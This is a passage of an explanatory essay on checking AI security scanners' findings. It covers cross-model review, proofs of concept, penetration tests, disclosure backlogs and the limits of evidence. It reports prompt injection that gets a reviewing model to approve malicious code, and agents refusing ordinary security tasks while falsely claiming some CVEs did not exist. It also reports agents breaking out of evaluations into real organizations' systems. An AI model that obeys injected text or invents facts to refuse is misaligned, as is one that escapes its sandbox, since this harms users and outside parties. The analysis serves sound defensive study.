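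Of the 6,596 findings the second system removed, 5,442 were duplicates. It set aside only 1,154, about 14% of the distinct findings, for other reasons, such as being low-risk or filed against the wrong repository. These figures give little support to Cloudflare's claim that the second model acts as an "unbiased" third party. The second model could also search Cloudflare's internal wiki, tickets and configuration files, which the first could not. With the same access, the first model might have set aside many of the same findings.

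The share of reports that the first validation rejected fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare credits better background information for the searching agents. But the pipeline also uses validation failures to rewrite later prompts, so some of the drop may come from prompts tuned to what the validator accepts. Human review of a sample of accepted findings from before and after the drop could help separate the two explanations.

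Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many bugs its pipeline misses. A single run of an early version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found, and repeated runs of the current version still find new bugs.

Cloudflare's newer service for customers may rely on one vendor. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues at the company write that it uses OpenAI models both to find flaws and to validate them. The two steps could use different models, but Cloudflare designed its internal pipeline to avoid depending on a single vendor.

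### GPT and Claude review each other

A single developer can set up a similar cross-check in an afternoon. In *I let GPT and Claude independently audit my startup*, jacyjason describes checking an unreleased personal growth app. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each audited the server, website and mobile code without seeing the other's work. These two audits took about 57 minutes in total. jacyjason then gave each model the other's report and told it to challenge everything and look for missed flaws. All four passes took about 73 minutes.

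Severity ratings moved in both directions. One report rated a hardcoded signing secret Critical, but the other model checked how logins worked and lowered the rating to Medium. An account takeover flaw went up to Critical after the reviewer found a second route through old code. The models also dismissed two reported flaws, one because the app never ran the code and the other because the behaviour was intended.

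While checking GPT's findings, Claude also found that a faulty search pattern in its own audit had wrongly reported part of the code as clean. It searched again and confirmed five problems it had missed. Without GPT's report, Claude might have had no reason to recheck that code, although the account doesn't show whether a second Claude audit would have made the same correction.

jacyjason was surprised by how much the first two reports had in common. Some of this probably came from the prompt, which gave both models the same long checklist. It mentioned access control, rate limits, leaderboard manipulation, mobile deep links and scaling problems, and both reports covered all of these. As with STRIDE, two models that fill in the same headings can look more alike than their individual findings are.

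The developer checked every finding by hand before accepting it, but no human tester had yet attacked the app. The account therefore shows that the exchange changed the reports, mostly for plausible reasons, but it doesn't show how many flaws remained. jacyjason doesn't claim that it does, and warns that two models can agree that something is fine and both be wrong.

### Five confirmed vulnerabilities in curl

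The curl project had people who could authoritatively assess a model's findings. Its software transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a report the project received in May 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone else had run the model on about 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

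Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The fifth was an ordinary bug.

"Confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own work. According to the report, subagents read the files, and the main session then inspected the source again before recording a finding. This may have helped with factual errors, since Stenberg found barely any false positives among the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the same report. It helped less with deciding what counts as a vulnerability, which depends on what the curl project promises its users. A second vendor's model with only the source code could easily have made the same mistake.

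People who agree on the facts can still count the results differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. One of those four is the ordinary bug, which the maintainers regarded as a real defect mislabelled as a vulnerability.

AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had also examined this code before Mythos did. Over the previous eight to ten months, their findings had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

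That is a reasonable judgement of what Mythos added to curl, but the short list doesn't show how the tools compare. The earlier tools had the easier bugs to find, as Stenberg acknowledges, and the project had since fixed what they found, so Mythos couldn't report those flaws. For the same reason, the team couldn't use the overlap between the tools to estimate how many flaws remained. A fair comparison would run all the tools on the same older version of the code.

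The evidence is too thin to support Epoch AI's conclusion that the earlier tools seem to have found everything in curl that Mythos could otherwise have found. Mythos found one vulnerability they had missed, and nobody ran Mythos on the older code. Researchers also reported more suspected flaws afterwards, while Stenberg was drafting his post.

### What practitioners say they do

Surveys suggest that people who use AI for security work mostly rely on their own judgement to check it. Kholoosi, Le and Babar surveyed 60 practitioners in 27 countries for *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 51 of them had used AI tools to manage vulnerabilities. Of those 51, 80% treated the output as a recommendation that a person had to review, and 6% let the tools make decisions with little human oversight.

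The researchers also asked how people verify language models' output. In the written answers, they counted 29 mentions of expert-led checks and 17 of comparison with other tools or models. Some practitioners also reproduced the problem in an isolated environment. One trusted an answer "just based on my feelings" if it made sense.

These counts refer to passages in the answers, so one person can account for several. The researchers recruited all the participants through a freelancing website in spring 2025, and employees of large companies may work differently. The survey shows that cross-checking was already familiar then, but it didn't measure whether people who cross-checked made fewer mistakes.

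Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people in security operations centres, which watch company networks for attacks. Work in these centres differs from scanning source code, but it also involves deciding whether a warning is real. False alarms have long been the main burden. As staff handed more of the work to language models, they began to worry more about missing real attacks by relying on the models too much.

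About half of those interviewed blamed unreliable answers on missing context, such as a company's priorities or how its systems fit together. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a similar experience when it used two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI on code. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, its false positive rate was about 30% but fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching. A team whose tools lack this context may gain more by supplying it to one model than by buying a second.

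GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends running its AI audit more than once, because a second run can give entirely different results, and suggests using a different model for that run. This is a sensible way to find more flaws, but not to judge what the new model adds, because a second run with the same model could also have given different results.

### Costs that do not appear on a bill

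The lcms2 flaw shows that a reviewer's veto can reject a real flaw. In Refute-or-Promote, one convincing refutation in stage A is enough to reject a candidate. Suppose the three opponents in stage B have the same veto, and each of the five opponents across both stages wrongly refutes 10% of real flaws. If their errors are independent, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of real flaws get past all five, compared with 90% if they all make the same errors. Independent errors usually help cross-checking, but they cause the team to lose more real flaws when any reviewer can veto a finding.

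The losses also depend on which model does the reviewing. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, tested two Claude models as validators. Opus 4.7 produced about 3.5 times fewer false positives than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 caught nearly every real vulnerability. Opus 4.7 would save more reading time, but Opus 4.6 might be safer if the reviewer's rejections are final. The model that is best at finding flaws may not be the best reviewer. In a blog post that Axios cites, the security company XBOW called Mythos "extremely powerful" for auditing source code but less so for validating exploits.

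Agarwal acknowledges that the method has no automatic way to recover a real flaw that the reviewers reject, and suggests adding a separate agent to argue for any candidate they reject unanimously. If the reviewers often rejected real flaws, checking even a small random sample of the rejections would probably reveal it. For example, if a tenth of Agarwal's 135 rejected candidates had been real flaws, checking 25 at random would have found at least one about 95% of the time.

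Models sometimes refuse security work, which can leave a team with fewer opinions than it thinks. jacyjason first chose Claude Fable 5 for an audit, but its safeguards flagged the request, so Opus did the audit instead. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In Agarwal's campaigns, agents refused only 6 of about 940 tasks, but in two of those refusals they wrongly claimed that certain CVE numbers did not exist.

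Anyone who reads the output can see a refusal, but a technical failure may not be visible. Cloudflare warns that a service error sometimes arrives as ordinary text, which makes a failed task look like one that finished and found nothing. Cloudflare therefore repeats any search that ends with no findings. Without a check like this, a team may count a failed second scan as agreement that the code is safe.

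Sending code to a second vendor gives another company access to it. In second-model review, that vendor also receives a list of suspected, unfixed flaws, which would be more useful to a thief than the code alone. Cloudflare's second model also needs the company's tickets and configuration. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees discussed leaks of sensitive data as one of the main risks of using language models. A team can avoid a second outside vendor by running an open model on its own machines, though that model may be a weaker reviewer.

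Cross-checking is also less reliable when an attacker has written some of the models' input. The interviewed staff repeatedly raised attacks on the models themselves, which the researchers had left off their list of risks. Kellogg argues in *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations* that an attacker who can influence a reviewing model's input can get it to report no problems, and that adding another model doesn't help because the attacker can influence that one too.

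Kellogg is writing about software that asks a model to approve generated code while users wait. He recommends AI review during development, where colleagues usually write the code. The distinction is less clear when a scan includes code from strangers. For example, a model that examines the photo service's image library also reads whatever the library's outside contributors wrote in the comments.

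Kellogg's claim that a competent attacker will always succeed is stronger than his argument supports. Text that misleads one model may fail on another, and the resulting disagreement would draw attention to the code. But an attacker can often try the text on both models first, so agreement between them is weaker evidence about strangers' code than about the team's own. Kellogg recommends limiting the damage a program can do if the review fails. The photo service could run its image library in a separate process that can't open the albums, which would protect the photos even if every model approved a malicious version of the library.

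## Testing against reality before an incident

Confirmation by any number of models is still a judgement about the system rather than an observation of it. A team can get some ground truth before an incident by running a proof of concept, commissioning a penetration test, or asking an expert to review a sample of the tools' output. These methods expose different errors, and none of them finds every real flaw.

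### What a proof of concept settles

A proof of concept is a good way to expose a false belief about what code does. The ten reviewers who endorsed a non-existent flaw in OpenSSL shared such a belief, and a single test refuted it. A successful test also shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, at least in the configuration tested.

*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) describes how the security company Xint uses these tests to measure its AI scanner's false positive rate. The scanner flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities in 600,000 lines of OpenSSL and rated 17 of them critical. A researcher produced a working proof of concept for 14 of the 17, and Xint counts the other three as false positives, a rate of 18%. The rates for the most severe findings in two other programs were 19% and 22%. Each test usually took 15 to 20 minutes, because the scanner's reports include the conditions that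 trigger the flaw.

A failed test doesn't prove that a finding is false, since the tester may have missed the input that works, as Agarwal's reviewers did with lcms2. Xint's actual false-positive rate for critical findings may so be below 18%. The rate could be much higher for the other 394 findings, which the 18% doesn't cover, and Leano acknowledges that false positives may be more common at some severity levels than at others. For critical findings alone, three failures in 17 tests are consistent with a long-run rate from about 4% to 43%.

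These tests can't reveal missed flaws, because a tester can only try what somebody has reported. They also don't fully establish how severe a flaw is. Echo found that many of the flaws that worked were less severe than the models had reported.

### When a test measures itself

A test can also succeed for the wrong reason. During the wolfSSL campaign, Agarwal had a proof of concept meant to detect a leak in the library. It instead detected its own calculation of a nonce, a number that a cryptographic program should use only once, so it appeared to confirm a leak it hadn't detected. Agarwal then added a rule that tests must measure the target's behaviour, not their own by-products.

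The path traversal test on the photo service could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose a script uploads a picture named `../../settings` to a copy of the service on the same machine, then looks for a new file outside the photo folder. If the script first saves the picture to disk under that name, the operating system puts the file two folders up, and the check succeeds whatever the server does. A second model that reads only the test log would see that the file had appeared and would probably confirm the finding.

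Running the script without the upload step would expose the mistake, because the file would still appear. The engineer can also repair the flaw and rerun the test. If the test still succeeds, either the repair doesn't work or the test is measuring something else. If a test finds nothing, the engineer can plant the flaw in a copy of the code and see whether the test detects it.

### Following a design threat on a working build

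Design threats seem harder to test because every line of code may be correct. Oscar Andersson, chief technology officer of the security vendor Oplane, argues that a test can still show whether they are real. In Help Net Security's June 2026 interview *Reachability makes AI threat modeling worth the trust*, he proposes judging a design threat by whether its attack path leads to real harm on a working build, rather than by opinion.

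His example is an open-source project with more than 35,000 stars on GitHub. Scanners warn that it accepts uploads of any type, but the warning looks harmless because of the site's content security policy, an instruction that browsers should run scripts only from the site's own address. The attack gets past this in four steps:

1. The attacker uploads a script and an SVG picture that loads the script.
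2. The site makes both files available at its own address, without requiring a login.
3. When a victim opens the picture, the browser runs the script, because the policy permits scripts from that address.
4. The script creates an access token for the victim's account, which keeps working after the victim resets the password.

According to Andersson, a test on a real build confirmed the whole chain. He doesn't name the project, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Still, the example shows how two models could agree on the wrong answer if both correctly observed that the policy blocks scripts from other sites and looked no further.

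Andersson admits that some design flaws take a lot of work to reproduce. For those, he asks for a specific attack path with stated preconditions, so that a sceptic can dispute each step. This standard is sensible, but it relies on expert judgement again.

Testing a working build also can't show what a service ought to allow. The test is enough in Andersson's example because nobody would defend a design that lets strangers take over accounts, but it wouldn't be enough for the forwarded album link. The method also requires a working build, and a design threat is usually easiest to fix before anyone has written the code.

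### Penetration tests and expert samples

A penetration test can expose flaws the tools missed, because the testers look for their own way in instead of working from the tools' list. They also attack the service with its real settings, so they may discover that nobody switched on a protection described in the design document. Böhme (2024) notes in *Guarantees in Security* that one person at that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest demonstrated successful attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, despite years of expert work to defend them.

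The testers' findings can also help measure the tools. Suppose the testers find ten flaws in the photo service without seeing the AI reports, and the tools had reported six of them. The tools then seem to find about 60% of the flaws that such testers find, although with only ten flaws the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the testers had read the reports first, the comparison would be much less useful, because the reports would have influenced where they looked.

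Penetration testers miss flaws too, because they have limited time and may not think to test what an employee with database access could do. Their results also go out of date. Andersson calls annual penetration tests "photographs" because each later change to the code makes them less accurate.

An expert who reviews a sample of findings can judge matters that a test can't, such as whether link forwarding breaks a promise to users. If the sample is random, the team can estimate what share of all its findings are false. To find missed threats, the expert has to sample parts of the system instead. On the photo service, the team could choose five types of user request at random and have the expert analyse them without seeing either model's output. Any threat that only the expert finds is one that both models missed. The expert may still overlook the same threat as the models, especially if all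 of them rely on the same incomplete description.

### More findings than people can review

People have to do this checking, and AI tools now produce findings much faster than people can review them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. The table combines May figures from Help Net Security with later figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The later figures also include findings by other Claude models.

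| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by a firm | 21,119 | 31,590 |

Between these dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while the models added about 91. At that pace, the firms would need nearly three years to clear the backlog, even if the models added no more findings and the firms skipped the 3,225 that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers.

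Sending vulnerability reports directly to maintainers, without further assessment, leaves the checking to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes dashboard text that put the number of reports in May at 1,596, across 281 projects. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its reports directly, at the maintainers' request. In OpenAI's project with the security firm Trail of Bits, by contrast, the firm's engineers triaged every finding before it reached a maintainer, according to *AI Finds the Holes* (2026).

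### Whether the 90.8% applies to the rest

Anthropic prioritizes findings rated high or critical, so the firms did not draw the 1,900 findings at random. According to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing, Mythos had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those. About nine in ten reviewed findings therefore had such a rating, compared with 27% of all candidates. With a random sample, the rate for all candidates would probably be within about 1.3 percentage points of 90.8%, but Echo warned that the 90.8% might describe only the best candidates.

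Reviewers upheld 1,587 of the 1,752 findings with high ratings. Subtracting these from the published totals leaves about 148 lower-rated findings, of which reviewers upheld about 139, or 94%. The lower-rated figures are estimates because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752. They give no sign that lower-rated findings are less often real, but 148 findings not chosen at random are weak evidence about nearly 17,000.

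The November rate is mildly reassuring. If the firms had started with the most convincing findings, the rate should have fallen as they worked through the list, but it rose. However, newer models had contributed findings by then, and those models may be more accurate.

Anthropic extrapolates only within the findings rated high or critical. Reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 they checked, so Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be high or critical. This is safer than applying 90.8% to all findings, but it still assumes that the reviewed findings are typical. If the share were half as large among the 4,450 unreviewed findings, the total would be about 2,500.

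Testing a random sample of 200 of the 21,119 unreviewed findings would give a better answer, estimating the share that are real to within about 7 percentage points. At Xint's 15 to 20 minutes per test, one researcher could do this in less than two weeks, though findings without clear trigger conditions would take longer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the firms' verdicts aren't always final either. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that curl's maintainers accepted only one of five findings, far below Anthropic's rate of 90.8%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Anthropic's rate counts real bugs that maintainers decline to fix. An outside firm might therefore have upheld some of the findings that the maintainers rejected.

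Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions the rate because Anthropic's public ledger then listed 202 fixed findings and 247 withdrawn or duplicate ones. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, under Anthropic's definitions, an entry can count as withdrawn if somebody edited its details or the bug was already known, and neither makes the bug false. Most of the findings reported to maintainers were also still waiting for a fix.

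### What observation can refute

Testing can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Herley (2016) examines this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes, which nobody can observe in advance. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but if nobody has broken in, the system may be secure or the attack may not have happened yet.

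| Claim | Can observation confirm it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| This system is insecure | Yes, through a successful attack | No |
| These measures are enough to make it secure | No | Yes, through a successful attack |
| This measure is necessary for security | No | No |

To refute the claim that a security measure is necessary, someone would have to find a secure system without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. The weaker claim that a measure improves security is hard to refute for a similar reason. Herley compares such measures to lifeboats. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless.

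Herley concludes that security measures tend to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to decisions about removing measures, where nobody can refute the objection that the system will become less secure. A second AI tool could become permanent for the same reason, even if it finds nothing the first one misses.

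His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, a team can test whether two models together miss fewer of 20 planted flaws than one model does in two runs, whereas no observation could refute the claim that a second model makes the photo service safer.

*Towards a Science of Trust* (Pavlovic, 2015) had already described the same asymmetry, and the replies to Herley mostly dispute its importance rather than its logic. A reader commenting on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a 2016 post on Bruce Schneier's blog, objected that security is a matter of degree, so you can compare two systems without calling either secure. Herley's paper covers this case. For example, you can measure how many guesses a password withstands, but that alone doesn't show whether its owner will suffer fewer break-ins.

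In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym argue that many criticisms of security research as unscientific rely on a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. The practical difficulty remains, because Herley takes no position on what counts as science and is mainly concerned with security measures that no evidence could justify dropping.

Böhme's reply is the most useful for a security team. He accepts that some flaws will always slip through, and proposes using each one to improve the method that missed it. The team finds evidence that the system is insecure, repairs both the system and the method, and starts again. If a penetration test finds a flaw that two AI tools missed, the team should fix the flaw and find out why the tools missed it. If neither tool was given the configuration file, for example, buying a third wouldn't help.

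Even formal proofs need this kind of correction. Böhme describes the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of code, and proved that it kept information confidential under their model of the system. About four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could still leak through small differences in a processor's timing, which the proof didn't cover.

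### How little a quiet period proves

Herley's argument depends on the claim having no time limit. A team can set one and ask how often incidents might be happening, given that it has seen none. If incidents affect each system at a constant average rate of λ per year, and independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in T system-years is

P(no incidents) = e^(−λT)

If a company has run four systems for three years without an incident, it has 12 incident-free system-years. The highest incident rate per system-year, λ, that would still give a 5% chance of this result satisfies e^(−12λ) = 0.05, so λ is about 3/12, or 0.25. At 95% confidence, the company therefore can't rule out one incident every four years per system, or one a year across all four. To rule out a rate above one every 50 years per system, it would need about 150 system-years without an incident.

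This assumes the company notices every incident. If it notices only half, the same quiet period is compatible with one incident every two years per system. Someone who copies private photos without changing anything may leave no sign the company would notice.

A period without incidents is even weaker evidence that a second tool helped. Suppose the tool would halve each system's incident rate, from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of no incidents in 12 system-years would rise from 30% to 55%. By Bayes' rule, seeing none would multiply the odds that the tool works this well, rather than not at all, by only about 1.8.

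The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the number of flaws, because attackers never use most flaws. *AI Finds the Holes* cites an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers used about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025. If a system had 100 remaining flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to an incident, it would still have a 37% chance of having no incidents.

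### Errors that an event exposed

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows how long a shared miss can last. Researchers disclosed it in April 2014, about two years after it first appeared in a released version. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The static analysers of the day had missed the flaw, so a team that ran several of them would have had no disagreement to investigate. A test with a false message length would have exposed it, but someone first had to think of trying one.

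In July 2026, two AI companies' security evaluations turned out to be less isolated than their operators had assumed. OpenAI's agents broke out of one evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported at the end of the month.

These incidents show the danger of leaving a basic assumption untested, though none is documented as involving a failed cross-check of AI threat models. If two models were told, wrongly, that an evaluation had no route to the internet, both could leave outside organizations off their lists of possible victims. Before the evaluation starts, an engineer could test the assumption by trying to connect from inside it to an outside server that the team controls. A successful connection would prove the assumption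 false, but a failed one would rule out only the route tried.
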